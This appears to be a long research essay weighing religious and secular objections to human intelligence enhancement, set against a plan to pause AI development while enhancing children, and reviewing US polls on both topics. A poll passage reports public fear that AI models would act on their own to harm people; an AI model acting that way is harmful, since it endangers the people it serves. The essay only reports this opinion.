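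Parents could meet the objection to discarding embryos by ensuring that every embryo is eventually born, but selection would then be useless for enhancement. Louisville Public Media's *Southern Baptists oppose IVF procedure at Indianapolis convention* (2024) reports that Zachary Sahadak, a Southern Baptist from Ohio, told his denomination's 2024 meeting that he had one son through IVF, another on the way and ten more embryos. He promised that all ten would be born, to his own family or another Christian one. When every embryo is born, choosing among them settles only the order of their births, and the average intelligence of the children stays the same.

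A clinic could in principle edit a single embryo and implant it, but in practice researchers destroy embryos to test the method. Benson-Tilsen prefers selecting or editing cells before they become eggs or sperm. This comes closer to avoiding the problem, because no embryo exists yet and parents could then create only the embryos they meant to carry. Scientists would still probably have to test the technique on embryos first. Treatments for adults do not involve embryos unless their makers use cells or data from embryo research.

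### The child as a gift

The Congregation would forbid IVF even if no embryo ever died. It holds that a child should come from the sexual union of a married couple, and that conception in a laboratory gives technicians a power over the child contrary to the equality of parents and children. It specifically called injecting sperm directly into an egg "intrinsically illicit". The leading schemes for editing embryos would inject Crispr in that same step.

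Southern Baptists share the idea of the gift but draw a looser rule from it. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On the Ethical Realities of Reproductive Technologies* (2024) criticised "genetic sorting" based on "parental preferences" and told members to use only methods that respect every embryo, especially in the number created. It also encouraged couples to consider adopting frozen embryos, whereas the Vatican had praised the intention behind such adoptions but raised moral objections to them. Andrew Walker, who wrote the resolution, holds a view closer to the Vatican's, and told Louisville Public Media (2024) that he would never deem IVF ethical for anybody.

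The messengers affirmed that all children are gifts "no matter the circumstances of their conception". If a selected child is as much a gift as any other, whatever is wrong with selection must lie in the parents' attitude or in the practice, not in the child. Parents already shape their children by choosing a spouse, a diet in pregnancy and a school, and most still love the child they have. Embryo selection can also be defended on the ground that it doesn't alter the child's genes.

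Believers can answer that a child can resist schooling, whereas a parent edits an embryo before there is anyone to object. That difference is real, although a child doesn't consent to being born with unedited genes either. The deeper worry is that a mother who has paid to select an embryo with a high intelligence score may find it harder to accept a child who turns out ordinary, and these scores are currently inaccurate enough that many such children would be.

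This objection applies more strongly to the pause-and-enhance plan than to ordinary parents, because the plan's advocates want enhanced children to help with AI. The International Theological Commission repeats an older Catholic teaching that nobody may treat human beings as "a mere means or instrument to either the species or society". A scheme to breed alignment researchers would plainly violate that teaching, but advocates can reply that the plan doesn't need one. Parents would choose enhancement for their own reasons, as Benson-Tilsen expects, and a few of the children might later work on alignment, just as some children become surgeons without their parents having used them. This reply works as long as the parents' and children's choices stay free. It weakens if a government is paying for each year of a pause and wants results from a particular generation.

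The Catholic ethicist Charles Camosy doubts that the choices would stay voluntary. He predicts "a sort of soft compulsion" on all parents as optimisation gets cheaper, and suggests that health insurers might refuse claims for children whose parents had not optimised them (quoted in The Catholic Herald, 2026). A law could forbid insurers to do that, but it could do less about parents who fear that an unselected child will fall behind at school.

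The gift objection applies to every method parents use to choose a child's genes, including Benson-Tilsen's, but not to adults who choose a treatment for themselves. Secular writers also make a version of it.

### Limits and the weak

The third objection is to the aims of enhancement, so it can apply to adults. The International Theological Commission fears that enhancement starts from resentment of the human condition and ends in an elitism that makes some people seem "superfluous". It imagines a superior, equipped humanity living beside a "primitive" one, with no agreed basis for deciding who joins which. It also says that disability can be an occasion for good, wisdom and beauty, and that dependence is part of every human life. The Congregation had gone further in 2008, comparing the discarding of embryos for disease or disability with past discrimination by race, religion and class.

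However, someone can value an ability without thinking less of people who lack it. The Catholic Church runs universities, and people don't think that teaching calculus insults those who will never learn it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make people more capable so that they can solve AI safety and keep everyone alive, including disabled people. This seems enough to answer the charge that supporters of enhancement must despise the weak.

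The principle of equal worth is a weaker answer to concerns about consequences. A society in which some people are 50 IQ points above the rest might come to treat the rest badly, even if it professed that everyone has equal worth. Governments could reduce this danger by funding genetic enhancement so that it is free to everyone. But even free embryo selection would do nothing for people already born, so everyone now alive would be in the less intelligent group.

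Whether enhancement surpasses humanity depends on how far it goes. A child who gains a few IQ points from embryo selection stays well within the ordinary range. Benson-Tilsen's "strong" amplification would make geniuses common without creating a new kind of person. People more capable than von Neumann would surpass humanity on almost any reading of Leo's phrase. The theologians would count all three as enhancement, since they define it as going beyond what is "normal or average", but their warning against an "evolutionary leap" fits the last case much better than the first.

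The table shows how far each objection reaches if a believer accepts it in full.

| Method | Embryos are persons | A child is a gift | Surpassing limits devalues the weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection for intelligence | Forbids it | Forbids it | Counts against it |
| Editing embryos for intelligence | Forbids it while research or treatment destroys embryos | Forbids it | Counts against it |
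| Selecting or editing eggs and sperm | Allows it if parents carry every embryo and research destroys none | Forbids it | Counts against it |
| Gene therapy to raise healthy adults' intelligence | Does not apply | Does not apply | Counts against it, more strongly for larger gains |
| Drugs or brain implants for healthy adults | Does not apply | Does not apply | Counts against large gains; small ones may be acceptable |
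| Treating adults whose minds are failing | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Catholic teaching raises a separate objection to gene therapy in healthy adults. The Congregation accepted gene therapy on a patient's body cells for "strictly therapeutic purposes" and rejected genetic engineering for anything other than medical treatment, in language broad enough to include adults. It worried about attempts to improve the gene pool and about one person dominating another, but a consenting adult who doesn't pass on his altered genes does neither. Its fear that people without the favoured qualities would be stigmatised does apply to adults.

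Drugs and implants are therefore the kinds of enhancement most likely to overcome all three objections. The theologians list both as fields of enhancement and leave open how far people may go. The easiest path would start with medicine. If doctors developed an implant for dementia and found that it also slightly sharpened healthy minds, a Catholic hospital would already have accepted the device before anyone asked about enhancement. None of the objections apply to the last row of the table, but that row isn't enhancement.

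### From teaching to law

The Catholic and Southern Baptist texts leave little room for political toleration of enhancement. The Congregation wrote that respect for the embryo "should be the basis for all legislation in this area". The Southern Baptist Convention has asked Congress for specific prohibitions since its *Resolution On Genetic Technology And Cloning* (1997). It returned to the subject in *On Human Species-altering Technologies* (2006) and, after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited children, in *On Opposing Human Germline Editing* (2019).

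| Meeting | Subject | What the messengers resolved | What they asked of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 17–19 June 1997 | Genetic technology and cloning | Recognised the importance of research into cures; opposed prenatal testing "for the purpose of abortion decisions" | Ban human cloning and the supply of embryos for experiments |
| Greensboro, 13–14 June 2006 | "Species-altering" technologies | Supported gene therapy in patients with serious genetic illnesses; could not endorse germline modification "at this time" | Ban germline modification and human-animal hybrids |
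| Birmingham, 11–12 June 2019 | Germline editing | "Condemn human germline alteration" | Make it illegal and "unfundable by tax dollars"; agree treaties against it |
| New Orleans, 13–14 June 2023 | AI | Human dignity must be central to any rules | Develop, regulate and use AI with care |
| Indianapolis, 11–12 June 2024 | IVF and embryos | Use only methods that respect the embryo's right to life | "Restrain actions" inconsistent with the dignity of frozen embryos |

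Their position on germline editing hardened between 2006 and 2019. The earlier messengers justified a ban by the technique's current unpredictability, much as the Congregation called germline therapy illicit "in its current state". Both left open the possibility of reconsidering if the method became safe. In 2019 the messengers condemned the practice without the qualifier "at this time". They still cited the risks, along with eugenics and the destruction of embryos, so a safer technique would remove only one of their reasons.

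The Congregation objected to editing embryos because of the risks and because it involves IVF. Neither reason would apply if doctors could one day safely correct a disease gene in a man's sperm-producing cells and he then conceived a child in the ordinary way. The Congregation's rejection of non-medical engineering would still rule out using the same treatment to raise intelligence.

The Southern Baptist demands are almost exactly the reverse of the pause-and-enhance plan. Southern Baptist messengers want a national ban and international treaties on germline editing, but careful development of AI. A campaigner for an AI treaty would find that they already accept that some technologies should be banned worldwide, but the plan might need germline editing.

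Southern Baptists have been more lenient about IVF, which many of their members use. Their 2024 resolution passed overwhelmingly, but it did not call for a government ban, as The Independent explained. It also prescribed no specific measures, and Southern Baptist resolutions do not bind local congregations. This reluctance to seek a ban may also protect embryo selection, since a law against it would have to regulate the fertility clinics that Baptist families depend on.

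### Believers who permit more

Other traditions reject the claim that a person exists from conception, so they lack the strongest religious objection to embryo selection. The Talmud describes an embryo in its first forty days as "mere water", and many rabbis give an embryo outside the womb an even lower status. Orthodox authorities commonly let couples test embryos to avoid grave inherited diseases such as Tay-Sachs. Many Muslim jurists hold that the soul arrives 120 days after conception, while others say 40. Many permit IVF and testing for serious disease as long as the egg and sperm come from a married couple. They are generally much more reluctant to let parents choose traits unrelated to health.

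A church can accept some parts of reproductive medicine and object to others. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints discourages the use of donated eggs or sperm but leaves the decision about IVF to the married couple. Among mainline Protestants, the Episcopal Church approved IVF for married couples in 1982, and the United Methodists long supported gene therapy for patients while opposing changes that descendants would inherit.

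A few believers welcome enhancement. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the Latter-day Saint church, teaches that technology is one of the means God has given humans to become more like God. The Christian Transhumanist Association treats technology as a way to take part in God's renewal of creation. Both groups are tiny compared with the churches whose teaching they reinterpret, but the idea that humans share in God's creative work is widely held. The leaders who drew a red line in Rome against superintelligence also affirmed a human "capacity to co-create with the Divine", and even the International Theological Commission calls human beings agents in the evolution of the universe, provided they respect its laws.

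Jewish leaders such as Goodman and Bashevkin may be the likeliest religious allies for a plan that combines AI restraint with human enhancement, since they have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence and their tradition can permit embryo testing. But signing that call doesn't show whether they would support selecting embryos for intelligence, and a rabbi who permits testing embryos for Tay-Sachs may well object to testing them for IQ.

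## Do secular critics of AI also oppose enhancement?

Many secular critics of AI also oppose enhancement. But the best-known secular arguments against enhancement date from the decade after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1996, and they concern genes rather than machines. Whether people who accept these arguments would reliably support an AI pause depends partly on whether the premises also count against AI.

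### Repugnance and dignity

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who later chaired George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, observed in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass 1998) that most people found human cloning revolting but could not explain why. He conceded that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept things that once repelled them. Still, he thought that in crucial cases disgust expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He wrote that hardly anyone can fully justify their horror at incest between a father and a consenting daughter, yet nobody distrusts the horror for that reason. He concluded that the burden of proof lies with those who would dismiss such feelings.

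Kass also argued that cloning would confuse the child's identity, turn procreation into manufacture and make the cloners despots over the cloned. The first objection applies only to clones, but he extended the charge of despotism to "other forms of eugenic engineering". For Kass, human dignity belongs to embodied creatures who are begotten by two parents and will give way to their own children. He told Congress in *Preventing a Brave New World* that uncontrolled biotechnology threatened a "post-human" future.

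Critics nicknamed Kass's argument from repugnance "the yuck factor". According to BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor*, they want policy to rest on reason, not on reactions that evolved to protect us from spiders. The more damaging reply is that Kass offers no way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice. Many white Americans once felt horror at interracial marriage, and they too believed they were sensing the violation of something profound. Kass's other examples include rape and murder, but these have victims, so people can know they are wrong without feeling repugnance. His case therefore depends mostly on his stated objections, above all the one about manufacture.

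Disgust is also a poor guide to the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a program that improves its own code far more than a chatbot that flirts with a child, but only the chatbot disgusts many people. Kass's wider outlook is more useful to them. In the lecture *Brave new biology*, Kass (2006) complained that nearly all societies are "wedded to the modern technological project" of conquering nature, which surely includes AI. But that project also includes most of modern industry, so a critic of all of it has no special reason to single out superintelligence for a ban.

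### Human nature and equal rights

In 2004 *Foreign Policy* magazine asked eight thinkers to name the world's most dangerous idea. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who sat on Kass's council, chose transhumanism. In *Transhumanism* (Fukuyama 2004), he argued that equal rights rest on the belief that everyone shares a human essence, which "dwarfs manifest differences in skin color, beauty, and even intelligence". He asked what rights people who altered that essence would claim, and what rights everyone else would keep. He also warned that our good traits depend on our bad ones, so nobody could foresee the result of changing one. He thought, for example, that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love.

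The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then a leading transhumanist, replied the same year. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, found three assumptions in the argument about rights:

1. There is a unique human essence.
2. Only individuals who have it possess intrinsic value and deserve equal rights.
3. Enhancement would eliminate it.

Bostrom doubted that humans have a unique essence, but he concentrated on disputing the claims that only beings with that essence matter morally and that enhancement would remove it. He argued that a conscious alien capable of moral choice would plainly matter, whatever her essence. If "essence" just means the capacity for moral choice, a better memory or a longer life would not remove it, and equality before the law has never required people to have equal abilities.

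Fukuyama's wording supports Bostrom, because if the shared essence dwarfs differences in intelligence, a child 30 IQ points above the average has it as fully as anyone else. The argument could therefore apply only to enhancement far beyond any existing human. Fukuyama's worry about how people would behave is harder to answer, and Bostrom accepted part of it. He thought enhanced people might suffer discrimination or benefit from it, and he wanted enhancement to be as cheap and widely available as possible.

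Fukuyama's premise fits some kinds of AI restraint. His "red line around the human being" supports the Pro-Human AI Declaration's refusal to grant AI legal personhood, whereas Bostrom's example of a space visitor suggests that a conscious machine might deserve rights. Fukuyama's question "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" also applies to rival AI laboratories at least as well as to rival parents.

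Republican politicians have started to use a populist version of the argument against both technologies. At the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley said that the transhumanist ideal "rejects the common man's worth" and that AI "threatens the common man's liberty", according to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*. Fukuyama may no longer be an ally. First Things' *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama* complains that he now disregards the limits on technology that he carefully set up when he was younger.

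### The drive to mastery

The political philosopher Michael Sandel opposed enhancement but thought most of the usual objections to it were weak. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) pointed out that some athletes have always had better genes than others, and that enhancement would be no less fair than this if it were safe and open to all. In his view, the claim that embryos are persons is not an objection to choosing a child's traits in itself, since a clinic could sort sperm before conception. He also argued that parents who choose a child's genes don't take away her freedom to choose them herself, because nobody has ever had that freedom.

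Sandel was troubled by the attitude behind enhancement, "a Promethean aspiration to remake nature". He argued that parents who cannot choose their children's traits learn what the theologian William F. May called an "openness to the unbidden". He thought parents should still heal a sick child and help a healthy one develop her talents. He granted that genetic enhancement resembles expensive tutoring and relentless sports training, but concluded that those practices are often excessive too.

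Sandel also thought enhancement would harm society. People buy health insurance together because they don't know who will fall ill, and if a test could tell them, the healthy would leave the pool. Similarly, he argued, successful people owe something to others because their talents are good luck. If talents came from deliberate choice, he feared, the successful would think of themselves as self-made and feel less obliged to share.

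However, an enhanced child would not have earned her genes. Her parents' decision would be as much a matter of luck for her as the natural lottery is for other children, so she would have the same obligations. She might not see this, but many naturally talented people don't either, and Sandel himself called the danger speculative.

A second reply is that the old eugenics was wrong because states coerced people. Philosophers who defend "liberal eugenics" would leave the choice to parents. Even John Rawls, the leading philosopher of American liberalism, thought that everyone had an interest in having greater natural assets. Sandel answered by comparing two sperm banks. The philanthropist Robert Graham opened one in 1980, hoping to breed very intelligent babies from Nobel laureates' sperm. The other, California Cryobank, recruited tall, educated donors because its customers wanted them. Sandel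 thought that anyone troubled by Graham's bank should be equally troubled by California Cryobank, since both made children "into products of deliberate design". By that standard, the private market that Benson-Tilsen favours is no better than a government programme to breed alignment researchers.

Sandel's essay does not discuss AI, but its objection to mastery counts strongly against superintelligence. Even a safe machine that could rearrange the world to suit us would give us more mastery than any earlier technology. A consistent follower of Sandel would therefore want AI development halted permanently. Such a person could join Yudkowsky and Soares in campaigning for a pause, but would see the safe superintelligence they hope will end it as another kind of failure.

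### The designed child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that genetic enhancement would threaten the child's autonomy. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (Pugh, 2015) separates two of Habermas's arguments. In the first, parents who choose a trait expect the child to use it in a certain way. A child can resist her schooling, but a daughter who rejects her parents' plans for an edited trait still has the genes they chose for that purpose. In the second, a person can see herself as the author of her own life only if nobody else designed its starting point. Some people object that nobody chooses their own genes anyway. Habermas uses the second argument to reply that chance, unlike a parent, has no intentions.

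Habermas exempted the treatment of grave disease, since doctors can presume that almost anyone would consent to it. But Pugh notes that correcting a disease gene replaces chance with design, so on the second argument it should also damage the child's sense of authorship. Some parents also play music to a child in the womb for its benefit, and nobody thinks this undermines the child's autonomy.

Defenders respond to the first argument that intelligence and a good memory are useful for almost any plan of life, so parents who enhance them do not impose a particular plan. Habermas replied that parents cannot be sure of this, because someone who is unable to forget may find memory a curse. Pugh compares parents who enhance their children to parents who read bedtime stories, who also cannot be certain that the stories will do good but reasonably act on what is likely.

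Pugh does not consider these replies decisive. A few children might hate what their parents had done, and might hide their distress because the treatment had cost so much. McConnell (2010) goes further in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, concluding that such objections resonate with people but give no good reason to prohibit enhancement. That seems right for ordinary families, though parents who had a girl enhanced in the hope that her generation could end an AI pause would be imposing a fairly definite plan on her.

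Habermas's premise supports AI restraint better than Kass's or Fukuyama's does. He objected to irreversible decisions that people make for others who cannot answer back, and a company that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be making such a decision for everybody, including people not yet born. Unlike Sandel's objection, this one could in principle be met if the public debated superintelligence and agreed to it, which is close to FLI's condition of strong public buy-in.

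### Inequality and eugenics

Critics on the left worry more about who would get enhancement. Marcy Darnovsky, a former executive director of the Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), a progressive group in California, argues that the mere "perception" that modified children are biologically better would worsen inequality (quoted in the CGS newsletter *Spotlight on surrogacy regulation*, 2026). Her argument applies even if enhancement doesn't work, because employers and schools could still favour these children.

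D'Agostino (2026) reports in *Optimized Offspring* that Orchid Health charges $2,500 to screen each embryo and that a cycle of IVF starts at about $15,000. A couple with ten embryos would pay about $40,000 before a pregnancy began. Pelliccioni (2026) writes in *Against Designer-ish Babies*, published for the anti-abortion and anti-war group Rehumanize International, that the predictions are more accurate for people of European ancestry because genetic databases contain more of them. A government could subsidise the price, but correcting that bias would require much more data.

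Sandel noted that making children taller is collectively self-defeating, because nobody would gain an advantage if everyone grew. Intelligence is different because a clever scientist's discoveries benefit people who are no cleverer than before, and a researcher who helped to prevent extinction would help the poor as much as the rich. This answers the complaint that only the buyers would gain, but not Darnovsky's fear of snobbery.

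Many of the same critics see embryo selection as a revival of eugenics. Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907 and sterilised more than 2,500 people, according to the CGS newsletter. Parents who choose an embryo are forcing nobody, but disability advocates answer that voluntary choices can also express contempt. Some extend this objection to medicine. Jaipreet Virdi, responding to a newly approved gene therapy for deafness, warned that such treatments risk presenting deafness as "a problem in need of eradication". Kass, Sandel and Habermas all accept treatment for disease, so on this point some disability advocates are stricter than the bioconservatives. These advocates could resist even enhancement that started as medicine for adults.

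Concern about inequality is also a reason to act against AI companies, whose owners could gain enormous wealth and power. But taxes, antitrust law or public ownership would address that concern as well as a halt would, and probably sooner. *An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025) draws on the governance of genetics for lessons about governing algorithms, and so assumes that algorithms will remain in use.

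Critics on the left also notice that the same people fund both AI and human enhancement. D'Agostino reports that Sam Altman was an early investor in the first company to sell polygenic embryo screening and has backed Preventive, the start-up researching embryo editing. Mother Jones (2026) put its article about Benson-Tilsen in an issue on "our new AI overlords". Benson-Tilsen wants to stop the work that made Altman powerful, but a reader of that issue could easily take them for allies.

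Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about Silicon Valley's ideologies, directly attacks the people who wrote the plan. *The TESCREAL bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) links the pursuit of human-level AI to eugenics through a set of futurist beliefs that includes transhumanism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The label obscures an important disagreement, because it applies to both people racing to build superintelligence and people trying to stop them.

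Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Torres objects that Yudkowsky and Soares want only a delay. The review quotes a 2024 MIRI report saying that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". It also quotes Yudkowsky comparing an ordinary child, in a future where parents could have a "transhuman" one, to one whose parents had deliberately disabled it. Torres calls this outlook eugenics.

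Some of the quotations are offhand remarks from interviews, and Torres reads a great deal into them. But Torres is right that Yudkowsky and Soares hope the halt will end in a safe superintelligence. They think this is possible, while Torres thinks nobody could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself. If so, there would be no solution for enhanced people to find, and making AI safe would not be a reason to enhance them.

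### Where the organisations stand

The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank in Washington, objects to embryo screening in terms close to Sandel's. In a statement announcing a poll, EPPC (2025) said screening would turn parents from recipients of a gift into "consumers looking for a product made to order". The statement does not mention AI.

*The New Atlantis*, which endorsed the Declaration, published a longer criticism in June 2026. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) starts with Nucleus Genomics' advertisements in the New York subway, which told parents to "Have a smarter baby". Fechtel notes serious doubts about whether genes can predict such traits, but he thinks the science may well improve, so he doesn't rest his case on its failures. He is more interested in parents who wonder whether they are doing everything they should for the children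 they hope to have. Once screening is on sale, a responsible parent has to decide whether to use it, and refusing is also a decision. Sandel had predicted this "explosion" of responsibility. Prenatal vitamins burden parents in the same way, and few people would ban them, but vitamins do not rank one possible child above another.

Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, opposes embryo scoring but is enthusiastic about much of AI. Waters (2025), in *The Hidden Biotech Stakes of AI Moratorium Debate*, opposed a "moratorium", meaning a federal freeze on state AI laws, not a pause in AI development. She wants the United States to lead in AI-enabled biotechnology, but she also wants states to be free to restrict the software that grades embryos, which she thinks leads to "a consumer-driven form of eugenics". Laws like those she supports are a practical risk for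 the pause-and-enhance plan. Polygenic scores come from algorithms, so a state law on AI in medicine could restrict embryo selection without mentioning genetics.

At the National Conservatism Conference, Steve Bannon denounced AI from the main stage. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wanted the Trump administration to set up negotiations between the technology industry and defenders of the family. In the WORLD column about the event, Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative policy group, praised Hawley's attack on transhumanism but argued that people can denounce an ideology or a business model "without denouncing a technology as such". He wants politicians to steer AI. Joe Allen, Bannon's former correspondent, wrote a 2023 book subtitled *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, with a foreword by Bannon.

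Most other members of the AI coalition do work that has little to do with enhancement. A teachers' union negotiates over classrooms and jobs, and its members probably include both IVF patients and people who think IVF is wrong, so it would gain nothing by making them argue about embryos. Pause AI and ControlAI have a similar reason to avoid the subject, because they need supporters from every camp. The exception is FLI, which wrote the sentence in the Declaration's preamble against "altering" humanity.

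| Group or person | On AI | On enhancement | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPPC | Not mentioned in its statement on screening | Opposes choosing embryos by parental preference | EPPC, November 2025 |
| *The New Atlantis* | Endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence | Published an essay against embryo screening | Declaration, March 2026; Fechtel, June 2026 |
| Center for Genetics and Society | No stated position found | Opposes gene-edited "superbabies" | Center for Genetics and Society, April 2026 |
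| Emma Waters, Heritage Foundation | Wants AI development, with state regulation | Opposes embryo scoring | Waters, November 2025 |
| Rehumanize International | Not mentioned in its essay on screening | Published an essay against embryo selection | Pelliccioni, August 2026 |
| Émile Torres | Wants a permanent ban on superintelligence | Opposes it as eugenics | Truthdig, October 2025 |
| Institute for Family Studies | Endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence | Toscano condemns transhumanism; does not mention genes | Declaration and its launch release, March 2026 |
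| Steve Bannon | Backs a prohibition; wants the president to slow AI | Introduced a book against transhumanism | Foreword, 2023; Declaration, March 2026; speech, September 2026 |
| Joe Allen | Attended the meeting that led to the Declaration | Wrote a book against transhumanism | Book, 2023; meeting, January 2026 |
| Brad Littlejohn | Wants AI steered, not rejected | Praises an attack on transhumanism; does not mention genes | WORLD, September 2025 |
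| FLI | Wants superintelligence prohibited | Criticises "altering" humanity, without defining it | Declaration, March 2026 |
| Teachers' and actors' unions | Endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence | Not mentioned in the principles they endorsed | Declaration, March 2026 |
| Parents' groups | Endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence | Not mentioned in the principles they endorsed | Declaration, March 2026 |
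| Pause AI | Campaigns for a halt | Not mentioned in the principles it endorsed | Declaration, March 2026 |
| ControlAI | Campaigns for a ban on superintelligence | Not mentioned in the principles it endorsed | Declaration, March 2026 |

Ten of the 15 rows show opposition to enhancement, six to genetic selection or editing and four to transhumanism in general. Four rows record no position, FLI's position is unclear, and none shows support. Of the six that object to genetic methods, only *The New Atlantis* and Torres have also backed banning superintelligence. The organisations that know most about fighting biotechnology are therefore mostly not campaigning to halt AI.

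These shares do not describe AI's critics as a whole, because the rows are not a random sample. Six were included because the group or writer had publicly criticised genetic enhancement, so the count of opponents is bound to be high. MIRI has no row, but it would count as favourable to enhancement, since its president recommends it and its chief executive, Bourgon, endorsed the Declaration. A group that does not mention enhancement in one document may have taken a position elsewhere, or may never have had a reason to take one.

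## What do polls show about the public on AI and on enhancement?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in 2018 most opposed editing embryos to make children more intelligent. Both views are common well beyond the churches, unions and think tanks that campaign on these subjects. But people who want AI slowed do not necessarily want it stopped. The pollsters also questioned different people, nearly eight years apart, so their results give only a wide range for how many Americans hold both views.

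### Wanting AI slower and wanting it stopped

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The share worried about speed was lower in another September poll, in which half of the voters surveyed said AI was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

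Believing that AI is developing too fast does not commit a person to any particular policy. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. A law that protected drivers might satisfy him even if laboratories kept training more capable models. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But about half also said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. A long halt to AI development would make both of those goals harder to achieve.

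CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll, published on 18 September, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is discouraging for the pause-and-enhance plan, which requires a stop of about two decades. Slower development would give enhanced children more time to grow up, but probably not enough.

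Concern about extinction is also widespread. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. That worry leads more naturally to rules about who may use AI than to a halt, although a halt would also stop criminals from getting more capable systems.

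Polls find much more support for a ban when it covers only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes the institute's own online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. Sixty-nine per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably and there is strong public support for developing it. Nine per cent disagreed, and 22 per cent did neither. This is consistent with the CBS result, since a person can want to ban superintelligence and still want companies to keep improving ordinary AI.

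FLI wrote the demand it was testing, and the wording probably increased support. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and anyone who disagreed with this one might have seemed to favour building superintelligence before it was safe. Even so, the prohibition tied with preventing AI monopolies for the lowest support of any item in FLI's summary, while 83 per cent agreed that human operators must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly.

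FLI also asked voters to choose between two visions of AI, and 80 per cent preferred the one with more human control. That vision included protection for children, strong privacy rights and liability for companies, while the alternative offered fast progress, few heavy rules and decisions left to markets. Because voters could not choose both fast progress and protection for children, the result is good evidence that people want rules, but not that they want AI slowed.

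FLI gives a margin of error of 4.7 points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1, so FLI's weighting left the poll about as precise as a random sample of 435. The weighting depended partly on attention checks, including questions about politicians who don't exist, which are a sensible precaution in an online survey. With 69 per cent on one side and 9 on the other, sampling error matters much less than wording.

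Slightly fewer people are uneasy about AI in general than believe it is moving too fast. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally.

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed than in the United States. That is a problem for a halt that needs every capable country to join. But the question was about AI in daily life, and people who enjoy using a chatbot might still want their government to sign a treaty against superintelligence.

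### Editing for health and editing for intelligence

The two main polls on gene editing for intelligence are from 2018. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (Funk and Hefferon 2018) reports a Pew survey of 2,537 adults that ran from 23 April to 6 May. AP-NORC (2018) interviewed 1,067 adults from 13 to 16 December, a few weeks after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited children. Pew asked whether each use of editing was appropriate or took medical technology too far, while AP-NORC asked whether people favoured or opposed each use and let them answer "neither".

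| Purpose of editing | AP-NORC: favour | AP-NORC: neither | AP-NORC: oppose | Funk and Hefferon: appropriate | Funk and Hefferon: too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent or treat a serious inherited or congenital disease | 71% | 13% | 16% | 72% | 27% |
| Reduce the risk of disease later in life | 67% | 15% | 18% | 60% | 38% |
| Raise intelligence | 12% | 19% | 69% | 19% | 80% |
| Change eye colour or height | 10% | 18% | 72% | Not asked | Not asked |

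Americans objected to editing for intelligence almost as much as to editing for eye colour. In the AP-NORC poll, 51 per cent of all adults strongly opposed changing capabilities. In a separate question, 66 per cent called it morally wrong and 11 per cent called it acceptable.

The polls' wording differed in ways that could affect the answers. AP-NORC asked about intelligence and athletic talent in one question, so respondents who approved of raising children's intelligence but not their athletic talent had to give a single answer. Pew offered no neutral option, which probably explains why its shares of both approval and disapproval are higher than AP-NORC's. Neither pollster gave a reason for raising intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would say the reason is to prevent human extinction, and some respondents might have answered differently if they had heard that.

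The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable genome editing, complains in *What Does “the Public” Think About Heritable Genome Editing?* that a poll's questions strongly implied that editing would be precise and successful. If they did, the poll probably overstated support for medical editing. Opposition to editing for intelligence would also look firmer, because people who reject editing even when they assume it will work are unlikely to change their minds just because scientists make it work.

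Research on editing human embryos is also unpopular, even when the aim is medical. Funk and Hefferon found that 65 per cent thought gene editing would take technology too far if it required testing on human embryos, while 33 per cent thought it would be appropriate. In an AP-NORC poll, 48 per cent opposed federal funding for such tests and 26 per cent favoured it. Embryo selection can spread without public money, but a government that wanted to speed up germline editing during an AI pause would have to defend unpopular spending.

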